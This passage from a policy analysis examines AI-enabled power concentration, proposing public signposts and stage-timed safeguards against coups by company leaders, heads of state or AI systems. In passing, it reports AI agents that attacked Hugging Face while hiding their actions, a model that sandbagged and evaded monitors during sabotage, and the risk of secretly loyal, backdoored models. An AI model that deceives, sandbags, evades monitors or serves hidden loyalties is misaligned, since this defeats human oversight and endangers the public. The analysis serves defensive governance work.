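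The sceptics also point out that a chief executive whose secretly loyal AI was caught interfering with a government could claim that it had gone rogue. Investigators might struggle to disprove this, because a hidden loyalty and a goal the AI acquired by accident can produce the same behaviour. They would need to examine who had been able to change the model's training, even if the AI seemed to have acted alone.

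## Signs that power is moving from one actor to another

Once a model has interfered with a government, it is probably too late to start investigating who changed its training. Noticing the danger sooner requires signposts, meaning events or measurements that show power moving from one actor to another. Journalists, legislators and foreign governments mostly can't see inside an AI company or a defence ministry, so useful signposts must be visible in public sources.

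No existing index or set of indicators tracks how power shifts among the people and organisations that shape AI, so *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes one.

### Indicators that researchers have proposed

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview from 2025, the host asked Tom Davidson what might help predict an AI-enabled coup. Davidson said he did not have "an amazing answer" but suggested watching:

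- how far the leading developers are ahead of one another and of open models
- whether companies share their strongest capabilities with the public, or at least with several trusted institutions
- the revenue and value of AI companies
- how much government and military work AI does, and how well its guardrails stop illegal uses
- whether Congress, the courts or the public can see how companies and officials use dangerous capabilities such as weapons design
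- the usual measures of democratic health, such as fair elections, press freedom, censorship and surveillance

Researchers already measure some of these signs. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the indicators show how dangerous the situation is, but not which actor is becoming more dangerous. For example, a growing lead for one developer helps its chief executive if the company controls its own models, but helps the president if the president controls the company. Davidson also said much of his worry did not come from indicators. His 10% estimate for the United States, which here covered the next 30 years, would be perhaps 2% if he ignored AI. The estimate was higher mainly because he expected fast AI progress with few limits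 on companies or the president.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and identifies features that help authoritarian rule, including merging large amounts of data, linking civilian administration with military systems, and leaving gaps in oversight. These features also appear in democracies and do not require advanced AI, so they could appear years before a leader has obedient robots. But a government might also merge its databases for ordinary reasons, such as paying benefits on time.

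The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a method from intelligence agencies, which separate indicators (events that would be worrying if they happened) from indications (evidence that they are happening). It lists seven indicators that people are losing control of AI, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5.

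Defining warning levels in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news, but the levels have to be precise. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could count as level 2, which covers isolated incidents. It also matches parts of level 4, because the agents showed at least three of the indicators at once, hid some of their actions and caused real harm.

### What makes a signpost useful

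A useful sign of a power shift is observable, appears before the shift, is hard to fake, and shows which actor is gaining. Few signs do well on all four criteria.

The most informative signs are often hard to observe. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) draws on earlier research and interviews with 14 experts to list 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. It rates five as highly valuable, but only two of those as highly feasible for outsiders to collect. For example, an AI system copying itself across computer networks would be very important evidence, but outsiders have little chance of seeing it unless regulators give them access. Nobody has confirmed a real case of an AI system outside human control, so the ratings could not be tested against one.

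Signs also have to appear early enough for people to act on them. Davidson thinks the danger of an AI-enabled coup might arise and be resolved within one four-year presidential term, with no election in between. A rule that lets one official command armed drones is a better warning sign than drones around the parliament, because there is still time to change the rule.

People can easily fake some signs. Bollinger and colleagues give a low value to continuous activity at an inhuman pace because it is easy to mimic. A company can also promise to keep humans in charge without changing anything. Contracts, budgets and court filings are better evidence, because lying in them can be expensive or illegal.

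The hardest part is telling which actor has gained power. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model on 3 September 2026. The ban is weak evidence about who controls AI, because it punished a company that had refused the government's terms but also kept one of the strongest models out of the armed forces. A better sign would be who can change or withdraw a model the government relies on.

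### Signposts for each transition

The table lists signposts for six transitions. The readings come from public evidence up to December 2026, and most concern the United States.

| Transition | Signpost | Public source | Reading in December 2026 | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to state | Who can stop a model's release | Agency orders, company announcements | Officials delayed two models in 2026 | A single delay over a real security flaw |
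| Developer to state | Who holds the model's trained parameters and can change them | Contracts, court records | Developers, though they can't see some military use | Officials keeping a copy for tests |
| Developer to state | Who decides what to train next | Licences, Defense Production Act orders | Developers | Subsidies for work already planned |
| State institutions to the head of state | Whether Congress and the courts can read the rules on AI | Published rules, hearings | Rules for reviewing new models are unpublished | Ordinary secrecy about hacking tests |
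| State institutions to the head of state | Whether one person can dismiss everyone who controls the government's AI | Laws, appointments | Largely true in the US and China | New staff after an election |
| Human to automated forces | Share of units that need no human crew | Budgets, military exercises | Probably close to zero | Drones that still have pilots |
| Human to automated forces | Whether one official can order a system to act without a second | Weapons directives, manuals | Unclear, and an updated US directive is overdue | Automatic defence against missiles |
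| Human to automated offices | Share of official documents that AI helped write | Documents run through a detector | Signs in four of ten sources | Officials using AI to polish their own text |
| Software lead to industrial lead | How long the number of robots takes to double | Industry counts | About six years | One year of subsidised buying |
| Software lead to industrial lead | Whether the same country leads in models and factories | Benchmarks, factory statistics | No: the US leads in models, China in factories | A new model that briefly tops one benchmark |
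| Humans to AI systems | How much AI supervises the training of other AI | Developers' announcements | A significant role for GPT-6 Astra | AI checks that people review carefully |
| Humans to AI systems | Whether monitors catch a model told to hide something | Developers' safety reports | Not always | A harder test than the year before |
| Humans to AI systems | Whether a shutdown works once people decide on it | Incident reports | Yes, in July 2026 | Staff who were slow to act |

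The figure for official documents comes from *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study that ran public documents from American and Chinese government sources through software that detects AI-written text. The detector found almost no AI-written text in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of it. The method needs no cooperation from either government, which is a big advantage in China. But it only measures whether AI drafted the text, and an official who uses AI to write a letter may still have made the decision in it.

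For the industrial transition, both the size and the direction of the American lead in software matter. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If that gap stayed roughly constant while Chinese factories automated much faster than American ones, power would be moving towards China even though the United States still had the best models.

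The signs that power is moving to AI systems have changed the most in the past year. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and that it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. The decline in people's ability to catch bad behaviour matters more as an early warning than this improvement.

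### How long models stay inside the company

One sign is the delay between a model's first use inside a company and its public release, which outsiders could in principle measure in days. The company's leaders have exclusive access during that time, so a longer delay would normally favour them.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on AI Futures Notes, a blog linked to the AI Futures Project, explains why a delay before public release matters. A model that builds its successor inside a company strongly influences the successor's goals, so outsiders who first see the successor when it goes on sale may be too late to correct a secret loyalty. A long delay also leaves the public and officials with an outdated idea of what AI can do.

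The post accepts that early release has drawbacks, since it helps rivals speed up their own research and may help criminals. It concludes, with little confidence, that delaying release without slowing down internal use probably does more harm than good.

The evidence from 2025 on the delay between training and release is vague. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, so the delay could have been two to nine months. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model with that level of ability for several months.

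In April 2025, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies might come to use their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems were in service. They noted that outsiders knew very little about how companies used AI internally.

Some of the dates for 2026 are much better.

| Model | Staff use | First selected outsiders | General release |
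|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February | 7 April | Apparently never |
| GPT-5.6 | Not published | 26 June | 9 July |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By 15 July | None planned | None planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | 3 September | Planned for the following days |

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a delay between internal and outside access, because Anthropic published the date on which it made an early version widely available to staff, after a 24-hour review. Selected partners got the model 42 days later, and the public got Fable 5, a newer model, 105 days after the internal release. If only public release of the same model counts, the delay never ended. All three ways of measuring the delay are defensible, and a company could choose whichever made it look best.

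The end date can also differ by ability, as it did with Fable 5. Its safeguards block high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks them, only to trusted partners. The public release therefore ended exclusive access to most of the model's abilities, but not to its hacking abilities, which would be especially useful in a power grab. Release dates also differ by country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI analysis of 375 model releases, notes that companies have released some models there late or not at all.

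The date when internal use began is harder to find. OpenAI requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use them, so it must know the date, but its safety overview doesn't give it. Outsiders can sometimes narrow it down. Astra solved several well-known mathematics problems before its public release, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, so the model was already in use by then. Training data can show the earliest possible date. Anthropic says the newest data used to train Fable 5.1 is from June 2026, so staff can't have used the finished model before then.

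An unreleased model is not necessarily a warning sign. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and producing data. The company told Axios it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests it may be specialised for internal work. The research result is more worrying for power concentration, because a company leader who wants to depend on fewer people needs AI that can do research.

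A shorter delay can give a larger advantage if models are improving faster, so interpreting the number of days requires an estimate of how fast they are improving. The same is true of the lead between rival developers.

Officials requested the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6, so it is better evidence of the state's influence than of OpenAI's. To show who is gaining power, a record of delays would need to include the reason for each delay and the separate dates when staff, officials, selected customers and the public got access. For example, if staff and officials had a model for months before anyone else, company leaders and the head of state could both be gaining power at the expense of Congress and the public.

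### What secrecy hides

Some signs are hidden from the public because governments have classified the evidence. The United States has not published its framework for reviewing new models, so outsiders can see that a model was late but not which standard it failed.

Companies redact their reports too. In February 2026 Anthropic said it removes text that could help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers could read the full version. Both reasons are sensible, but the company decides how to apply them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that had been left out of the public version of Anthropic's risk report, and a private document that included some results of monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Readers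 of the public version could not check the company's argument against the same evidence.

In its report on four developers in early 2026, METR stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Without revealing secrets, such statements help outsiders judge whether to trust the published text. If evaluators could no longer make them, that would itself be a sign that power is shifting. METR's October study of Anthropic, which was published without most of the evidence METR found most informative, may be an early example. The sign would be a false alarm if the company simply had a good security reason to withhold information at the time.

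Reports also go out of date. Anthropic (2025) finalised a pilot risk report 67 days after the latest evidence in it. By August 2026 the company had cut the gap to 30 days, but METR estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast by then. If so, 30 days brought about as much progress as 60 days had in 2025, and readers were hardly better informed about the current position than before.

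Shifts in power may become harder for outsiders to see. Bollinger and colleagues point out that much of the best evidence, such as companies' internal logs, is private. AI systems that run in the cloud leave traces that the cloud provider can see, but systems that run entirely on an organisation's own machines leave far fewer. Armed forces and security agencies have good reasons to run AI on their own machines, so the signposts for automated forces could become less reliable just as those forces become more important.

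Bollinger and colleagues suggest using procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings to spot institutions that are becoming more reliant on AI. These sources are easy to get in open countries but rate only medium for value. A budget can show that a ministry bought an AI system, but not whose orders the system follows.

A secret loyalty in an AI model might leave no public trace. Outsiders would have to look at who could have planted it, for example by tracking how many people at a developer can change a model's training without a second person's approval. A fall in that number would be an early and specific warning about company leaders, but developers do not normally publish it.

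## Which safeguards are needed before each stage

A warning sign helps only if somebody can act on it. If outsiders learned that one executive could change a model's training without anyone else's approval, they would need auditors with access to the model, a rule against this, and an authority able to enforce the rule. Each of these takes months or years to set up, and an executive or president who was already close to taking control would have a strong reason to obstruct them.

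### Why a safeguard has to come early

A safeguard has to be working before the actor it restrains reaches its peak-risk stage, so people have to start building it well before then. Suppose a company leader's chance of seizing power peaks in month 24, but from month 18 the leader no longer needs the staff who would insist on audits. The audit system then has to be working by month 18, and if it takes 12 months to build, work has to begin by month 6. A law that takes effect 18 months after it passes would have to pass at the start, when the danger still looked remote.

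A short delay in a safeguard matters most if the risk is concentrated in a short period. In the table of invented monthly chances, a company leader has a 1.20% chance of taking power during the 24-month company-led stage. If all of that risk fell evenly across the last six months, a safeguard that halved the monthly chance would remove 0.6 percentage points if it took effect at month 18, but only 0.3 if it took effect at month 21.

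Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they still expect safeguards to help, partly because some can't be changed without other people's consent. For example, a government can't alter a supplier's terms of service by itself. Even a removable safeguard might keep an opportunist from facing the temptation to seize power. And a leader has no good excuse for dropping a safeguard that takes little of researchers' time.

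The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since tested the point about consent. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and buy from others that accepted the Pentagon's terms. A contract restrains a government only if most capable suppliers insist on the same limits.

For a danger that may be a year away, company policies and contracts are the realistic place to begin, because laws are slow to pass and a company can adopt a policy in a week. Laws should follow because they are hard to repeal, whereas a company can abandon a policy as quickly as it adopted it.

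### Matching safeguards to stages

Davidson and colleagues drew up a table of candidate rules for the legitimate use of AI. Most of the rules are meant to block a particular route to a coup, and two apply to every route. The table below arranges the rules by stage, which the original does not, and adds some of their other recommendations.

| Before this happens | Safeguards that should be working | Whom they mainly restrain | Position in December 2026 |
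|---|---|---|---|
| AI research is automated | Audits for secret loyalties, logs of senior staff's use of models, shared access to the best research AI | Company leaders | Voluntary schemes at a few companies |
| The state runs or directs a frontier project | Oversight by the legislature and courts, rules against partisan use, several sellers of the project's models | The head of state and the project's director | Officials review new models under unpublished rules |
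| Armed forces and offices automate | Divided command, several independent suppliers, off-switches, AI that follows the law | The head of state, commanders and suppliers | The Pentagon's update of its rules on autonomous weapons is overdue |
| Robots and factories scale up | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons | Company leaders and other factory owners | Mostly laws written for human workforces |

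### Before AI research is automated

An audit for secret loyalties checks whether a model has hidden objectives. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the full history of changes to that code. A skilled plotter might leave no trace in the finished model's behaviour but would find it harder to hide every step of the work.

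Developers can take a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code calculated from all its trained parameters, and store copies in several safe places. If anyone later altered the parameters, the fingerprint would no longer match. This only detects changes made after training, so developers also need different teams to control different stages of development and several people to review the code. Davidson and colleagues think human teams should keep these separate roles even once AI could do all the work.

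Banning AI systems from helping anyone create a secret loyalty would also block detection research, because researchers have to build models with hidden loyalties to practise finding them. Davidson and colleagues suggest letting such work go ahead, logging it, and checking afterwards whether it matched the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need sign-off from more people, because they carry the greatest risk of producing a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

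Logs restrain a chief executive only if the people who read them do not answer to the chief executive. Auditors with weaker AI than the executives might miss a hidden loyalty, so Davidson and colleagues want employees from several teams, auditors and government testing bodies to have access to the most powerful research AI too.

These safeguards have the nearest deadline, which could fall in 2027 if Lifland and colleagues are right about automated research.

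### Before a state project, and before forces are automated

A state project needs outside oversight from the day it opens, because its officials could later classify the information a legislature or court would need. Davidson and colleagues recommend oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments. They want members of all the major political parties to be told what the AI can do and who is using it. They also prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models.

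Two proposed safeguards for automated forces are meant to stop one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates. Or a large group of weapons could act together but carry out an order only after several people had approved it, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The first design keeps something like today's chain of command. The second would be faster in battle, but the people who approve orders could all owe their jobs to the same president.

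Buying military machines from several companies helps protect against a coup only if no company supplies enough of them to stage one alone. In the invented country where three of ten brigades are enough for a coup to succeed, suppose all ten are now automated. If three companies supply four, three and three brigades, any one of them could stage a coup with secretly loyal machines. If five companies supply two brigades each, none could do so alone. But if all five used one developer's AI to design or pilot their machines, that developer could subvert the whole force. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the military to rely on several AI developers as well as several weapons makers.

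They also suggest a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and they could refuse. The off-switch needs the same divided control as the weapons, since anyone who held it alone could disarm the country.

### Before robots scale up

Davidson and colleagues argue that regulators should judge a factory by what it could make rather than what its owner intends. An automated plant that builds delivery drones would need close oversight if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch it to weapons. They apply the same reasoning to general-purpose robots. They also think private companies should not research weapons that could enable a coup unless the government supervises the work.

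There is more time to add this safeguard than the others, because companies cannot hide large factories and the number of robots is still growing slowly. Adding it late would be hard, though, because a government that had let one company build most of the country's automated industry might depend on the plants too much to close them.

### Where safeguards work against each other

State powers that check company leaders usually strengthen the head of state, who appoints many of the officials who use them. Weakening those powers to restrain a president would leave company leaders freer. Restraining both requires giving the powers to people who answer to neither, such as courts and legislators from more than one party, but they tend to act slowly.

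Open access is the one measure that weakens company leaders and heads of state at once, but it also hands dangerous tools to criminals and terrorists. Davidson and colleagues respond by treating each capability differently:

- **Strategy and persuasion.** Developers should usually make these public, because misuse is unlikely to be catastrophic and exclusive use could be very dangerous.
- **Hacking.** People who protect critical systems should get access first, and others later.
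- **Weapons research.** Few people should have access, but several government bodies should oversee it.
- **AI research.** Employees and auditors should share it.

Wherever the public can't access a capability, this approach relies on a group of trusted people, and whoever chooses the group gains power. Under the June executive order, developers and the government together pick the trusted partners for a new model. That could restrain a company leader, but it would do little against a president whose officials made the government's choices.

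For rules that turn out to be ambiguous, Davidson and colleagues consider training AI to follow a committee's interpretation, as officials follow a court's. But if AI systems throughout the army and the civil service always obeyed the committee, its members could stage a coup. Courts don't have that power today, because soldiers and officials would ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to rule. The best remedy Davidson and colleagues offer is to put enormous effort into testing the rules against strange and controversial cases beforehand.

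### A worked case: the power to block training

Suppose the US government gained the power to stop any large training run, and that this halved a company leader's chance of seizing power in every stage. Some risk would remain because officials might approve a run without noticing a hidden loyalty. The table starts from the invented overall chances and assumes that the president's chance of seizing power would rise by half if the president alone could stop runs, but by only a tenth if an agency with published standards and appeals to the courts held that power.

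| | No power to block | President decides alone | Agency with standards and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 2.64% | 1.32% | 1.32% |
| Head of state | 4.32% | 6.48% | 4.75% |
| Commander of automated forces | 2.76% | 2.76% | 2.76% |
| Sum | 9.72% | 10.56% | 8.83% |

In every column, the head of state ranks first overall and the company leader last. In the company-led stage, the company leader would still rank first, at 0.60% against 0.36% for a president who decided alone. The combined risk does differ between columns. On these assumptions, a power to block training reduces it only if that power raises the head of state's chance by less than about 31%.

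A president could also use the power selectively. If officials stopped only a favoured company's rivals, that company's leader might lose nothing and gain a longer lead. If that leader's chance stayed at 2.64%, the sum would rise to 11.88%.

Misaligned AI would probably fall in the ranking, since officials could stop a run after a bad test result. China's top leader would be unaffected and might catch up. A mid-sized state that uses a downloaded model would be barely affected, because the model already exists.

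A power to block only a model's release would let company leaders, and perhaps some officials, keep using the model inside the company while everyone else waited. A release licence meant to check those leaders could therefore extend their exclusive access unless it also covered internal use.

### Assessors inside the companies

The safeguard closest to working is placing outside assessors inside AI developers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic, with less access and narrower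 rights to publish.

Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. In its study that month, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew roughly what was missing, although some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

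In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors would make it riskier to plant a secret loyalty. But they cannot stop a training run, and both companies let them in voluntarily. A chief executive who feared discovery could narrow the scope of their work or end the agreement. Either step would at least be a warning if the assessors were free to announce it.

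Other developers may follow. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

In early December, the companies agreed that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its technical controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dates are early enough to matter before research is automated, but a company could meet them by hiring an auditor and giving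 it very little access.

### What the companies propose

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published rival plans for federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, should evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. OpenAI also wants annual independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and defences against insiders who might steal or tamper with unreleased models.

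*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the OpenAI plan with the same title, describes the plan as a sequence whose early steps nobody has taken. The audits and evaluations depend on methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. But Congress could quickly carry out the part of the plan that overrides state laws on the same risks, including a California law already in force. For some years there might then be neither working state laws nor a working federal system. Similar delays followed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, regulators had not settled which incidents must be reported.

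Khan also points out that the audits would check whether a company followed its own safety framework, so they would not show whether its reports were complete or its redactions justified. Because there are only about five frontier developers, direct government assessment could be quicker and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

Anthropic would give the government more power. Khan compares its June framework to aviation regulation because officials could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing to cover automated research as well as hacking and biological weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks Congress to override state laws only where a federal law covers the same safety functions.

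In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, let the government block risky training, and limit how fast AI can help build its successors. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable.

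Of these ideas, the waiting period most directly addresses the stage when the risk of a company leader concentrating power peaks. A secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next within weeks if nobody examined each generation first. A waiting period would give assessors time to do this, but it would be of little use if no outsider had access during those days. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already has a 14-day waiting period internally. That is much longer than the 24-hour review the company gave Claude Mythos Preview in February, but much shorter than what Amodei wants the law to require.

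Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry leader was shaping rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026) had already raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Karpf agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to regulate itself.

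Sacks's charge matters for the ranking because rules that only the richest developers could afford would leave fewer rivals to watch one another. Khan raises a similar worry that audits under OpenAI's plan could work like a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The effect on competition depends largely on where the threshold is set and who pays. But Amodei's plan would also put evaluators inside his own company and let officials halt its training, which would increase outside control over him. A good test of his motives would be whether Anthropic supported a version whose details its rivals or critics had written.

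### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

That last feature is new. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office dates the original FRONTIER Act to 23 July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, that version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good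 because of its sweeping override of state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

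The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external use. The evaluators could therefore test a model that a chief executive never intended to sell. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

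The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill passed at the end of June 2027, they would begin at the end of December 2028. The simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues suggest that automated research will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the limits on automated research would start six to 18 months after that.

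Because of the delay, there would also be 18 months when the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, could halt a company's work before most of the new standards applied. During that time the law would look more like the table's column in which the president decides alone. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring published reasons and a quick court appeal for every order to halt work.

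The table gives a judgment on each measure, assuming that the forecasts of automated research in 2027 or 2028 are roughly right.

| Measure | Earliest it could work | Stage it would be in time for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Already working at two companies | Automated research, though they can only observe and report |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the end of 2026 | Automated research, if auditors get deep access |
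| Amodei's waiting period | 14-day version running at Anthropic; a longer one needs a law | Automated research at Anthropic; probably too late elsewhere |
| OpenAI's blueprint | After CAISI gains staff and methods | A state project, by keeping Congress informed |
| FRONTIER Act | After the new regulator is set up | Possibly a state project |
| MONITOR Act | After the new regulator is set up | A state project, by putting the review of releases into law |
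| SAFE AI Act | Halting orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Halting orders possibly before automated research; the rest before automated forces |

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but any of these bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. If he signed a bill that limited the White House's informal power over releases, he would be giving up some of that power.

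All three bills concern models and the companies that build them, so they would do little about who commands automated forces or owns robot factories. The nearest opportunity to divide military command is the Pentagon's overdue directive on autonomous weapons, but the officials responsible for it answer to the president.
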